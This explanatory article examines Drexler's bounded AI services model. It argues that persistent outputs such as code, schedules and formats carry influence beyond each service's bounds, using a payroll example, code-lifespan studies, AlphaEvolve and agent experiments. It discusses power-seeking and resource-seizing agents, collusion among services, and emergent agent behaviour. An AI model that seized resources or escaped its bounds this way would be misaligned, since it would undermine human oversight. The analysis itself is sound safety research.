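# Bounded AI services and the lasting influence of what they produce

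## What is a bounded AI service, and why is it thought to be safe?

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence in which general capability comes from many task-focused services, including services that develop new services. It contrasts with an older picture of one very capable machine that pursues its own goals in the world, which writers on AI risk call an AGI agent, after "artificial general intelligence". The fullest statement of the services model is *Reframing Superintelligence*, by the engineer Eric Drexler (2019). He holds that people could use AI far more capable than themselves while avoiding the dangers of AGI agents, because each service does a limited job with limited resources and then stops. One objection is that limiting a service may not limit what its products do, since code, documents and infrastructure stay in use after the job is over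 and later services build on them.

Drexler wrote his account as a series of shared documents between 2016 and 2018, and the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, published them as a technical report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He was responding largely to discussions among AI safety researchers, who mostly assumed that advanced AI would be an agent. In a talk of the same title, Drexler (2018) argued that people made this assumption because they had no advanced AI systems to look at and instead abstracted from the intelligent actors they knew, human beings.

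His alternative starts from the way companies and laboratories create AI systems through research and development and use them to perform tasks. Research and development itself consists of fairly narrow technical tasks, so AI can gradually take those over as well. If a client wants something that no existing service can do, development services build a new one. Together, the services can then do anything an AGI agent could do, although no single service has to be able to do it all. In the talk, Drexler remarks that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the same role as "general" in AGI.

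### Text in, text out

Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. LessWrong, a forum with a long-running discussion of AI risk, defines an AI service as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time.

The standard example is machine translation. A user sends a text, the system returns it in another language, and the job is over. Mathematically, the translator is a function from character strings to strings. An episode is one run of a service, from the request to the delivered output, and a translator's episodes are independent of one another.

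The translator may still know a great deal. Knowledge of chemistry helps with translating a chemistry textbook, and a grasp of human motives helps with a novel, so developers have good reason to give it as much knowledge of the world as they can. Google's systems were already moving that way when Drexler wrote. One had learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs. Another, which spread its learning over many specialised sub-networks, had 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned. The task was still only to turn text in one language into text in another. A translator also doesn't have to learn while it is in use. Developers can train a system, release it as fixed software, and later use the experience of many copies to train a replacement.

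Many services are less passive than this. A self-driving car plans, decides and acts, and in his talk Drexler calls it an agent, though he admits that nobody has a sharp definition of the word. He still counts it as a service because its task, driving a passenger to an address, is bounded. So the model allows agents, but it is meant to work without agents whose goals have no end.

Even the translator leaves behind a translated textbook that students learn from for years. A persistent artifact is an output that remains in the world after its episode ends, and that people or programs can still read, run or rely on. A translated page is easy to overlook as an artifact because it does nothing until somebody reads it, but a machine can keep executing a program or a configuration file with nobody looking.

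### Why bounded services look safe

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments from stated premises that a system is acceptably safe. Drexler does not offer one. His points lie scattered over some forty loosely connected sections, and the numbered version here is a reconstruction:

1. Practical tasks are naturally bounded in scope and duration, or people can easily bound them.
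2. Convergent instrumental goals, which are subgoals useful for many long-term aims, pay only for a system whose aim has indefinite scope and duration.
3. Optimising a system for a bounded task suppresses planning and modelling that the task does not need.
4. So high capability need not bring the pursuit of power.

The claim about practical tasks covers more than small jobs like translation. Drexler lists the work needed to run a whole economy of services: asking users what they want, choosing and configuring systems, supplying resources, monitoring quality, pooling data and upgrading. Each of these tasks has a deadline and a budget. He also divides biomedical research into experiments, models, reviews and funding decisions, and finds it hard to imagine developers training one generic system on all of them. An AGI agent that took "cure cancer" as a single open-ended goal might steal resources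 or kidnap test subjects.

This is a claim about what people will ask for, and it could be wrong. Drexler says it is an open question how wide a range of tasks is bounded the way translation is. He also thinks somebody may build systems to make as much money as possible in the open world, which is a practical task with no natural stopping point.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would converge on the same instrumental goals: staying in existence, keeping their goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. These help an agent achieve whatever it wants in the long run. Drexler accepts this argument but points out that it applies only to agents whose goals concern the future. A translation system's only goal is to translate the current sentence, and self-preservation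 wouldn't help it do that.

A toy calculation shows the effect of the time limit. Suppose that seizing an extra server takes a system *c* units of effort and then adds *b* units per hour to its score, and that *T* hours remain before the score stops counting. Seizing the server is worthwhile only if *bT* is greater than *c*. That is almost certainly not the case with ten minutes left, but if there is no end date, any positive *b* is eventually enough.

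A time limit alone is not enough, because in the same sum a large *b* can make up for a small *T*. Drexler recounts that around 1990 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, pointed out to him that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could justify converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Chess is a narrow subject, but "best possible" sets no limit on effort. To count as bounded for this argument, a task needs a narrow subject, a deadline, and a limit or price on resources.

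Drexler argues that optimising a system harder for a bounded task tends to make it less dangerous, though people often assume the opposite. Engineers who push a design toward one purpose strip out whatever serves another, which is why a competitive race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. In AI, if the score penalises computation, a system that spends it modelling matters outside its task will lose to one that doesn't, and the winner, in his phrase, will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Developers can strengthen this pressure by setting the penalty well above the market price of computing.

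He requires the task to be bounded in space, time and scope, and the score to penalise resource use and side effects that matter to people. Under those conditions the argument describes a real pressure, but not a guarantee. It is also a little hard to reconcile with the ideal translator, which knows about psychology, engineering and much else. Optimisation can't have removed that knowledge, since good translation needs it. The claim must therefore be that nothing rewards the system for using that knowledge for anything else during an episode.

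Drexler's conclusion also draws on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom used it to warn that a highly intelligent machine might have a terrible goal, and Drexler points out that it could equally have a small one. He concludes that capable systems may seek power but don't have to, so people who want capable systems have a way to build ones that don't. He supports this with further arguments, including that collusion among services would be difficult, that any drift of the whole economy toward instrumental goals would not amount to a will, that people can understand systems built from opaque parts, and that developers have a list of external constraints to apply.

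### Process, aim and effect

All of this leans heavily on the word "bounded", which can describe at least three different things about a service.

- **The process.** The service runs for a limited time and uses limited computing power, money and access.
- **The aim.** The score that training optimises the system for depends only on the task at hand, and later events add nothing to it.
- **The effect.** What follows in the world from the service's work stays within some limit of size and time.

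The time and resource limits in the definition of a service apply to its process, while the premises about instrumental goals and optimisation concern its aim. Most people who ask whether an AI system is safe want to know about its effect. The three are easy to confuse because "bounded" can describe any of them.

A hypothetical firm with 400 employees asks a coding service for a script that calculates monthly pay. In ten minutes, the service reads the firm's pay rules, writes the script, checks it against last month's records and delivers it. The service keeps no memory of the job and has no stake in what happens next. The firm installs the script, which runs every month for ten years.

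The process was bounded, taking ten minutes and a few cents' worth of computing. The aim was also bounded, because the service's score did not depend on anything that happened after delivery. That score can be written as *q*(*o*) − *λr*, where *o* is the script the service delivers, *q*(*o*) is the script's quality as judged on delivery, *r* is the computing used and *λ* is the price of computing. The script's effect, however, consists of 120 pay runs, each of which pays 400 people.

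Suppose the script rounds everyone's monthly overtime down to the nearest quarter of an hour. Nobody asked for that, and the service had no motive for it; perhaps many of the examples in its training data rounded the same way. If everyone works some overtime, each person loses an average of about seven minutes a month. The whole firm loses roughly 47 hours a month, less than 0.1% of the hours worked, so the totals look right and the client accepts them. Over ten years, this adds up to about 5,600 hours of unpaid work.

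The argument doesn't depend on the script's mistake, since a flawless script would also have ten years of effects. Two scripts can get the same score on delivery and then have very different effects over the next decade, so bounding both the process and the aim doesn't bound the effect.

Drexler writes that when objectives are bounded, remote and long-term effects contribute no value to the score and so will be unintended, "not actively optimized". That is plausible, and it is a real gain, because a payroll service that steered the firm's finances ten years ahead would be far more alarming than one that makes rounding errors. But effects that nobody optimised still happen. If the score doesn't depend on what the script does in its seventh year, training pushes the script neither toward harm in that year nor away from it.

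He does suggest a way to supply the missing push. Developers can penalise the system for side effects that people would care about, and stronger optimisation should then actively reduce them. Elsewhere he lists permissible side effects among the ordinary ways in which people bound an objective, next to purpose, scope of action and resources. But setting the other bounds doesn't set this one. Somebody has to specify it and be able to measure it. To penalise the payroll service for what its script will do in the seventh year, developers must include a forecast of that year in the score. The service then has an aim that concerns the distant future, even if that aim is to have little effect on it. Perhaps a separate service could do the forecasting and leave the coding service with the same short time horizon as before. That looks like the better design, but it makes the safety of the result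 depend on how good the forecast is, and short episodes don't improve the forecast.

### The objection

Given that distinction, the objection holds even if every practical task is bounded, no service has any use for self-preservation or extra resources, and optimisation has removed all planning beyond the task. The same is true if every service is honest, cheap, quick and indifferent to the future. The stock of things that services have made still grows with each episode. Firms rely on it, and later services build on it. The bounds on the services do not apply to this stock, and whatever shapes it also shapes the world for as long as it stays in use.

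This kind of influence is unbounded in the sense that the bounds on the service do not limit it. It need not be infinite or bad. The firm could scrap its payroll script tomorrow, or the script could break when the tax rules change. In either case, the influence would end because of a decision by the firm or the tax authority, not because of the ten-minute limit on the service.

The objection is stronger because the features that make a service safe also make it ignore long-term effects. A system optimised to ignore everything outside its task won't pursue world domination, but it also won't consider the seventh year of payroll. An AGI agent with an open-ended goal would at least track what its creations were doing, for better or worse. In an economy of bounded services, nobody will attend to long-term effects unless someone takes that on as a separate task.

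Drexler says in his preface that the work as a whole makes problems about what AI systems might choose to do look relatively tractable, and that it draws attention to what humans might choose to do with their new capabilities. The payroll case fits neither category. Neither the service nor the firm chose ten years of rounding down, because the service's aim ended at delivery and nobody at the firm noticed, so a list of dangers sorted by who intended them will tend to miss it.

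A human contractor could have left the same script behind. Firms have handled software that outlives its author's involvement for decades, and nobody regards contractors as a threat to civilisation, so the problem ought to seem less alarming. But AI services differ from contractors in ways that matter here. Short episodes are an important part of the argument that services are safe, whereas nobody ever argued that contractors are safe because their contracts are short. Contractors also write only part of the world's software, and one can usually ask them what they intended. Drexler's services are meant to become comprehensive, so they would eventually produce most of what later services and people rely on.

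He comes close to the point in two places. In discussing oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions, he grants that an oracle inevitably affects the world through what its clients do with its answers, which can blur the line between an oracle and an agent. A script is an answer that, once installed, keeps having effects without the client acting on it again. And when he argues that human oversight need not slow down basic AI research, he separates that research from applications, notes that applications will typically affect people directly, and leaves their development outside the scope of the discussion. That separation makes sense for the question he was asking, but it means that his reassurance about fast research does not extend to deployed software such as payroll scripts.

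### What the services model does not rule out

Drexler also acknowledges that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe AGI agents. A collection of services that can build any AI system could also build an AGI agent, and would make building one easier. Because so many people want to see one, he expects somebody to succeed unless others actively prevent it. He thinks the services model mitigates the problem of controlling such agents but does not solve it. He hopes that security services of comparable ability will already be in place when one is built.

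The lack of a line between bounded and open-ended goals matters for the numbered argument, which treats aims as either bounded or indefinite. If real systems fall along a range, with longer episodes and looser budgets shading into open-ended goals, then boundedness has to be measured, and labeling a service "bounded" doesn't establish much. The toy sum about the server also has no threshold at which a task becomes unbounded, and its *T* and *b* can increase gradually.

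His other large concession is that services coupled together might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and some of it could be risky. He takes this seriously because evolution produced powerful agents, including humans, from much simpler cognitive systems without a designer. He again sees no bright line between deliberate planning and reactive behaviour shaped by blind selection. He expects perverse interactions among services to be routine, which he finds somewhat reassuring because researchers would meet many small failures before any large one and could learn which arrangements to avoid. He calls for research on how to design stable and transparent systems and on how agent-like behaviour might emerge from parts that lack it.

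The payroll objection is separate from that concession, because a single service working alone can produce the payroll script without any emergent agent. The two issues overlap when one service's output becomes another's input, since an artifact can link two services that never exchange a message. Drexler's own sketch of an automated engineering service includes such a link, because it stores new designs in a shared library so that systems can build on earlier results.

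## How does an output go on acting after the service has stopped?

During its ten years of use, the payroll script depended on things unrelated to the service that wrote it. Somebody kept a server running, a timer started the script every month, and the bank kept accepting the file it produced. Other outputs depend on different things, so different changes would end their influence.

### Documents, programs, triggers and formats

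Suppose the service also wrote a page explaining the firm's overtime rules. The page matters in the seventh year only if a clerk finds, reads and believes it. If nobody does, its influence ends without anyone having to decide to end it.

That influence can also come back. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that update their own memory, tools and working procedures, uses "state" for an object that carries information, outlasts the event that produced it and can affect later reasoning or action. It calls the capacity to have that effect "reusable influence". An object can sit in storage with no influence and regain it when a retrieval system loads it into a model's context. A clerk has to remember that the overtime page exists, whereas a retrieval system may need only a few matching words, so old documents could well matter for longer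 among AI readers than among human ones. The survey also distinguishes permission to store something from "activation authority", the right of a stored object to influence a later decision. A firm can let a service save notes without agreeing that later services may follow them as instructions.

Code can run without anyone reading it, but it needs a working machine, a compatible environment and a person or program to call it. Its influence ends if someone deletes it, if its callers switch to something else, or if its environment changes enough to break it, as when a new version of the programming language drops a function that the code uses.

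Scheduled jobs and triggers start without a request. A schedule might run the payroll script on the 25th of each month, and a trigger might create a tax record whenever a new employee appears in the database. Unlike a document, which stops mattering once it is forgotten, a job keeps running until someone cancels it, its password expires or the firm stops paying for the server. A trigger can also start new services. The firm could have the coding service write and install a patch whenever the payroll totals fail to match, in which case each run would still be bounded but the series of runs would have no end date.

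*ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied programs of this sort in a survival game where AI agents gather food, make tools, build shelters and fight. An agent could send commands one at a time or write programs that kept running in the game between calls to the model. Fourteen models played in one shared world for seven hours, all through the same coding tool. The stronger models first read guides and debugged scripts, then progressed in bursts once a script worked. Models that mostly sent single commands levelled off after a few milestones.

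This was a single run, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate what the programs contributed. They credit scripts for Gemini 4 Argon's fourth place, which took fewer than 2,000 actions, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 came third with more than 18,000. The results therefore only suggest a link between scripts and success. The game does show that a character can keep working while no model is running on its behalf. The programs had to obey the same rules as direct commands, so writing one gave an agent no extra powers. The models received a prompt at fixed intervals and could revise their programs, whereas the payroll service never returns to its script.

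Interfaces, schemas and standards work differently, by narrowing what people can build later. A schema describes the fields in a data file and what each may contain. Suppose the payroll script writes overtime in whole quarter-hours, and the firm's pension provider and tax software come to depend on that. If the firm then replaced the script with a better one, the new script would still have to supply whole quarter-hours. A format keeps this influence until enough of its users move to another format or someone writes a converter.

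An output can also pass from one of these forms to another. The overtime page might mention rounding to the nearest quarter hour as a convenience for people checking the figures by hand. A later service reads the page and puts the rounding into a program, and an administrator sets the program to run every month. Nobody has added any content, but a remark that a clerk could have ignored now sets people's pay. Chen and colleagues argue that inspecting content at its source is not enough, because words that are harmless as passing context can become critical once they are a rule in a workflow.

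### When does a chain of outputs stay limited?

An output can have effects beyond the bounds on its service by staying in use or by leading to more outputs. Someone may copy part of the payroll script, write tests for it, or ask a service to build a holiday-pay calculator on top of it. A simple branching model illustrates when such a chain of outputs stays limited. Its values are invented, so it does not measure how large the effect is in practice.

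Suppose each artifact leads on average to *R* further artifacts, each of which leads on average to *R* more. Counting the original, the expected total is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + …

If *R* is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − *R*), which is 5 when *R* = 0.8 and 20 when *R* = 0.95. If *R* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. At *R* = 1.05, it reaches about 221 after 50 generations.

This gives "unbounded influence" a precise meaning. The service's time limit and budget do not appear in the formula. They limit each episode, whereas *R* depends on how often people and programs build on an artifact, whether or not the total is finite. Tight bounds might raise *R*, because if episodes are quick and cheap, people will ask for additions and variants that they would not have paid a contractor to write.

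It would be hard to tell early on whether *R* was above or below 1. After five generations the expected total is 5.3 for *R* = 0.95 and 6.8 for *R* = 1.05. Noise in a real count could easily hide that difference. After 50 generations the expected totals are 18.5 and 221.

Outcomes are also uneven, which the average doesn't show. Suppose the number of direct descendants follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts of independent events, with a mean of 1.05. About 91% of original artifacts have a line of descent that eventually dies out, and the remaining 9% produce all the lasting growth. Someone who tracked a few randomly chosen outputs would probably conclude that outputs fade away.

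The model gives a corrected spelling mistake the same weight as a file format that every bank uses. It assigns each artifact one parent, although a program may build on dozens of libraries, and it can't represent two artifacts that are harmful only in combination. It also treats *R* as fixed, but *R* can't stay above 1 forever, because demand for payroll software is limited. People can also lower *R* on purpose. A firm that deletes its unused scripts every year has a lower *R* than one that never does.

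Counting artifacts also misses how long each one stays in use. Suppose each artifact produces *e* effects a month for *L* months and leads directly to *R* others, on average. If *R* is below 1, the expected total from an artifact and all its descendants is *eL*/(1 − *R*). The payroll script issues 400 payslips a month for 120 months, or 48,000 in total. With *R* = 0.8, the script and its descendants would issue 240,000.

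### How long code lasts

The payroll example doesn't show that ten years is typical. But software researchers have measured something close to *L* by tracking individual lines of code through a project's recorded history.

*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) followed 32.5 million lines in 120 popular projects written in the programming language TypeScript. Half of the lines disappeared within 3.0 years when tracked through every rewrite, or within 1.3 years when a moved or edited line counted as gone. The longer figure is the relevant one for lasting influence, because renaming a variable in the payroll script doesn't stop the script from rounding overtime down. That figure is probably a little too high, because checks by hand showed that the matching method missed about a quarter of deletions.

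In 2021, Spinellis and colleagues studied lines of code in projects with long histories and found a median life of about 2.4 years, according to *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)* (2026). They also fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for lifetimes. Its shape parameter was below 1 in every project, which means that a line's risk of deletion was highest when it was new and fell with age.

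More lines of code last a long time if the risk of deletion falls as they age. With a median of three years and a constant risk, about 10% of lines would last ten years. With a falling risk, given by a shape parameter of 0.8 chosen only for illustration, about 16% would. Ten years is therefore a long but not extraordinary life for a line of code, and a line that has survived its first few years is likely to stay for several more.

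Long survival is weak evidence that a line is good. Of the 11.0 million deletions that Gurov recorded, 45% happened when someone removed a whole file, and another 19% in changes that deleted more than a hundred lines from the file. Lines mostly disappear because someone drops the feature or module they belong to. Gurov's models could barely predict which lines within a project would be deleted in bulk like this. Given a pair of lines from the same project, they ranked the risk correctly 54% to 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They predicted small local edits better, at 71%, and much of that came from data on how a line had entered the file, especially how few lines were added with it. Neither result suggests that programmers steadily find and remove bad lines.

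People wrote much of the code in these histories, and AI-written code might be more disposable. Industry reports have suggested this on the grounds that programmers revise or revert more code soon after writing it as coding assistants spread. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested the idea on 648,959 lines of code from 215 open-source projects. The lines came from 2,794 accepted pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers review). Coding agents such as GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Devin opened about half of the requests, and people opened the rest. The study followed each line until somebody first changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025, and compared agents' code with people's code in the same project.

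When every pull request counted equally, people had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines by the end, against 34.5% of the human lines. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93), which means that at any given moment, an unchanged agent line was 17% less likely to change than a comparable human line. But a few enormous pull requests contribute a large share of the lines. When every line counted equally, the ratio was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20), which is compatible with no difference. When Rahman and colleagues compared only requests accepted in the same project in the same month, the gap also shrank almost to nothing for the agents that work under close supervision, although few months had both agent and human requests.

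The safest reading is that agents' code lasts about as long as human code over the first several months. This gives reason to doubt that the outputs of AI services will disappear quickly by themselves. The data don't cover the years that matter most here, since the typical unchanged line had been observed for only about seven months. The agents also date from 2025 or earlier, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. Gurov adds that treating any change as the end of a line's life is suitable for measuring how long agents' code stays as written, but not for measuring when it is gone.

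Survival also doesn't show that the code is sound. Rahman and colleagues point out that code may stay unchanged because it works or because nobody has found the defect yet. To look for signs of hidden defects, they examined why code was later changed. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the changes to agents' code and 32.5% of the changes to human code, a difference too small to mean much. This method can only detect defects that somebody eventually notices, so a study like this would have counted the payroll script as a success for ten years.

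### A scheduling rule in Google's data centres

The AI system AlphaEvolve found a short rule that helps decide which machine in Google's data centres runs which job. The rule's use after the service that produced it stopped is fairly well documented. AlphaEvolve combines language models that propose programs with automatic tests that score them. It keeps the results in a database and shows the models some of the better programs when it asks for new ones.

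Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns a stream of jobs to a very large number of machines. Each job needs processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, those processors are stranded because no further job will fit. Borg already had a rule for ranking the machines that could take a job, and AlphaEvolve's task was to find a better one.

According to the system's white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, the search started from the rule then in use. A simulator scored each candidate on historical records of jobs and capacity from across Google's fleet. The engineers then tested the best candidate on recent records not used in the search, and it again beat the existing rule. They installed it across the whole fleet, and measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator's results.

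The rule is short enough to give in full. Let *c* be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* the fraction of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives. The two ratios add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and to more than 2 otherwise, so the rule penalises lopsided use.

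Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 8 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 5 processors and 40 gigabytes free, so *c* is 0.8, *m* is 0.2 and the score is −5.25. Machine A has the higher score, so the job goes there and leaves half of each resource free. Machine B would have had 1 processor and 32 gigabytes left.

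Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced the system in May of that year, reported that the scheduling rule had been in production for over a year and saved an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google produced this figure and has an interest in it, but it comes from measurements on the working fleet as well as from the simulator. An undated Google Cloud page repeats the figure in the present tense. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, lists newer products of the system and gives no separate figure for the rule. If the rule is still in place, it has run for more than two years.

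Borg uses the rule to rank machines without AlphaEvolve or any language model, and the search that produced the rule ended before it went into production. The pattern is the same as with the payroll script, but *e* is far larger and the outcome is much better. The search scored candidates on past workloads, and the white paper describes the result as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity. If the mix of jobs changes, the rule will go on ranking machines by the same formula until an engineer notices that it is no longer the best one.

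Borg's design limits the damage that a bad rule could do. Borg first works out which machines are available and able to run the job, and the rule only ranks those machines. A poor ranking would waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine that can't run it. This limit applies to the artifact itself, and the payroll script had no similar limit.

The other feature is that people can read the rule. The engineers had considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to make the placements by trial and error. They chose AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and because, according to *AlphaEvolve*, code offers advantages in "interpretability, debuggability, predictability, and ease of deployment". An engineer can work out on paper why machine A was chosen over machine B, which is hard to do with a network's many weights. Since Google gave up no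 performance by choosing the code, the case doesn't show what the engineers would have chosen if the network had saved 1.4%.

The scheduling rule has at least one ancestor, since the search began from an older rule, and the computing power it frees presumably helps other work in ways that nobody could trace. It is easier to trace the influence of another AlphaEvolve output, a rule for dividing up the large matrix multiplications used to train Gemini, Google's family of language models. The white paper reports that this rule made the multiplications 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose programs, so one of its outputs has slightly reduced the time needed to build its successors. A 1% saving is far too small to imply an *R* above 1, but shortening training is one way an output can lead to others without anyone copying any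 of its code.

In the 2026 update, Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, says AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. Engineers can replace a scheduling rule with a software update, but they can't edit a circuit in a finished chip, so it stays in use until Google retires the hardware.

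## Can services with no memory of one another carry on one project?

One episode can continue another's work without remembering it, as long as the first leaves its results where the second will find them. The payroll script took a single ten-minute episode. A complete payroll system, with tax tables, holiday pay, pension files and screens for the clerks, would take much longer, but a series of short episodes could build it this way. The time limit on each episode therefore doesn't by itself limit how much they can build together.

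A shared store is any place where one episode can write and a later one can read, such as a code repository, a wiki or a database. With a shared store, a service can build the payroll system by repeating a short cycle:

1. Read the state of the work, including the code so far, the list of missing features and any notes.
2. Choose a next step that fits into one episode, such as loading this year's tax tables.
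3. Make the change and test it.
4. Record what changed, what failed and what remains to be done.
5. Stop.

The next episode repeats the cycle from the beginning. It makes little difference whether the previous episode ended a minute or a year ago, or whether another company's service did the work. Nothing in the cycle limits the number of episodes. At ten minutes per feature, a system with 600 features takes 100 hours, but every episode stays within its limit.

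Software called a harness has to start each episode and give the service access to the store. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes the harness as the layer of tools, memory, permissions and loops that turns a stateless language model, which keeps nothing from one call to the next, into an agent capable of long-running work. The survey argues that code suits this role because a machine can run it, people and programs can inspect it, and it holds the current state of a task in a form that later steps can change. The half-finished payroll code is therefore both the product and the main record of how far the work has got. Ending an episode clears the model's working memory but leaves the repository as it was.

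### Coordination through traces

In 1959, the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term stigmergy to explain how termites coordinate their building. Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared environment, without direct communication. A termite that finds a small heap of soil tends to add to it, so the half-built nest guides the builders. Ants similarly lay scent trails that lead other ants to food.

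Research on stigmergy has mostly dealt with large numbers of simple agents that follow fixed rules. A coding service that reads notes and decides which feature to build next is far more flexible. In both cases, though, the traces don't have to contain everything, because termites in a colony share the same instincts and episodes of one model share the same training. A two-line note may be enough for a later episode because it has the same knowledge of programming as the one that wrote the note.

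### How much memory can a trace replace?

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) puts this question in mathematical form. The paper uses "artifact" in a narrower sense than a persistent output. An observation *o* is an artifact of another observation *o*′ if, whenever the agent observes *o*, the probability that it observed *o*′ earlier is 1.

Their example is a reader, Alice, who folds the corner of a page when she stops and unfolds it when she starts again. When she picks up the book and sees a folded page, she can be certain she has seen that page unfolded before. She doesn't have to remember it, because the fold preserves the information.

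Their main result, the Artifact Reduction Theorem, concerns predicting what the agent will observe next. If a history contains an artifact, one can delete an observation from it and predict the next observation equally well. "Equally well" has an exact meaning here. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the amount by which knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. Let *N* be the next observation, *H* the full history, *E* the earlier observation that the artifact guarantees, and *H*′ the history without *E*. A standard rule splits the information into two parts:

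*I*(*N*; *H*) = *I*(*N*; *H*′) + *I*(*N*; *E* | *H*′)

The last term is the information *E* adds to the rest of the history. It is zero because the rest includes the artifact, which determines *E*, so *H*′ is as informative as *H*. Repeating the step removes one observation for each artifact, provided that each identifies a different earlier observation. For example, a history of ten observations with three such artifacts shrinks to seven.

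The proof requires the artifact to show with certainty that the earlier observation happened and when it happened. A progress note rarely provides that certainty. "Tax tables loaded" would be an artifact in this sense only if no service could write those words without having loaded the tables. Services make mistakes, so a real store contains mostly evidence about the past and few guarantees. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a more general theory would cover uncertain traces, and they leave it to future work.

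They also ran experiments to see whether a visible trace lets a smaller learner perform as well as a larger one. A simulated agent moved around a 13-by-13 grid, looking for a goal it couldn't see. Each square had its own faint pattern of speckles. Whenever the agent reached the goal, it scored one point and went back to the start. It learned by trial and error to estimate the value of each of its four moves as a weighted sum of the pixels in view. The smallest version had 16 weights per move and saw a 4-by-4 patch of pixels, while the largest had 576 weights per move and saw a 24-by-24 patch.

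The researchers ran each version 30 times with no path on the ground and 30 times with each of several kinds of marking. The averages below are the number of times the agent reached the goal per run.

| Marking on the ground | 16 weights | 64 weights | 256 weights | 400 weights | 576 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
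| Path eight steps longer than necessary | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Path that veers away from the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Geometric landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| Agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

The 16-weight agent that could see the shortest path reached the goal more than three times as often as a 64-weight agent without a path. It did about as well as agents with 256 or 400 weights and no path. Small neural networks also tended to benefit from the path, but much less.

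The shortest path is an unusually good trace, since the researchers had in effect marked the solution for the agent. The other markings gave the 16-weight agent little help, and the random path gave it none. Larger agents gained from all of them, including the path that led away from the goal. Martin and colleagues conclude that the agents were not simply following paths. Any marking probably makes similar squares easier to tell apart, and a larger agent can learn to use that. If something similar holds for services, a capable one could benefit a lot from notes that nobody wrote as instructions.

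The fading trail is the closest match to services working from a store, because the agent laid it down by moving around and later found it again. The score did not reward leaving a trail. The 256-weight agent with a trail reached the goal 7,599 times, against 6,434 for the 400-weight agent without one, which passes the study's test for external memory. That comparison slightly overstates the trail's benefit, because without a trail the 400-weight agent did worse than the 256-weight one. When both agents had 256 weights, the one with a trail reached the goal about 11% more often. The evidence was weaker at 400 weights, and the neural networks tested elsewhere in the study couldn't learn in this setting.

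These experiments used toy worlds with only one learner in each run, so no agent ever took over from another. The agent kept its weights when it returned to the start, so it remembered earlier attempts, and the markings added to that memory. The experiments support the claim that traces can stand in for memory inside an agent, but separate evidence is needed to show that agents with no memory of one another can carry on a project.

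### Artifacts that outlast their makers

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, examined agents that made things and had limited lifespans. Twenty agents, all using the same language model, started on a 50-by-50 grid where food was scarce. Each agent lived for at most 100 steps, and a run lasted up to 3,000 steps, or 30 consecutive full lifetimes. Agents could move, eat, message neighbours, give or steal energy, and reproduce. The model's weights never changed, and in the standard setup an agent carried only a short note from one step to the next.

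Agents could also leave texts on the grid, and any agent that later stood on the same square could read, edit, take or destroy them. To find out what the texts contributed, the researchers ran a version in which agents could write texts but no agent could see them afterwards. They ran each version five times.

For each new text, two Claude models then used the logs to judge which existing texts had influenced it, how original it was and what agents were using it for. In the standard version, the longest line of descent averaged 175 links. One line started with greetings and offers to collaborate, turned into rules for sharing energy, and later absorbed separate maps of where food was. By step 2,600 of another run, the original agents had been dead for at least 2,500 steps. After that point, agents wrote texts ordering everyone to report to a "command hub", and others replied with manifestos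 for independence.

When agents couldn't see the texts, the lines of descent stayed short. The setup partly guaranteed this, since agents can't build on what they can't see. Less predictably, these agents also wrote less, at 3.3 texts each compared with 5.3 when texts were visible, and their texts were simpler by the researchers' measures. They also helped one another less and split into more groups.

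Yet their populations lasted longer, for 2,251 steps on average against 1,671. The researchers suggest that agents with nothing to read had less to handle. For these agents, then, a shared store had a drawback as well as a benefit. Longer internal memory didn't help either. When agents received their last 20 steps of history instead of one, populations survived for only 755 steps and agents wrote fewer texts. The agents ran on a small model with 32 billion parameters, so newer models might handle both the reading and the longer history better.

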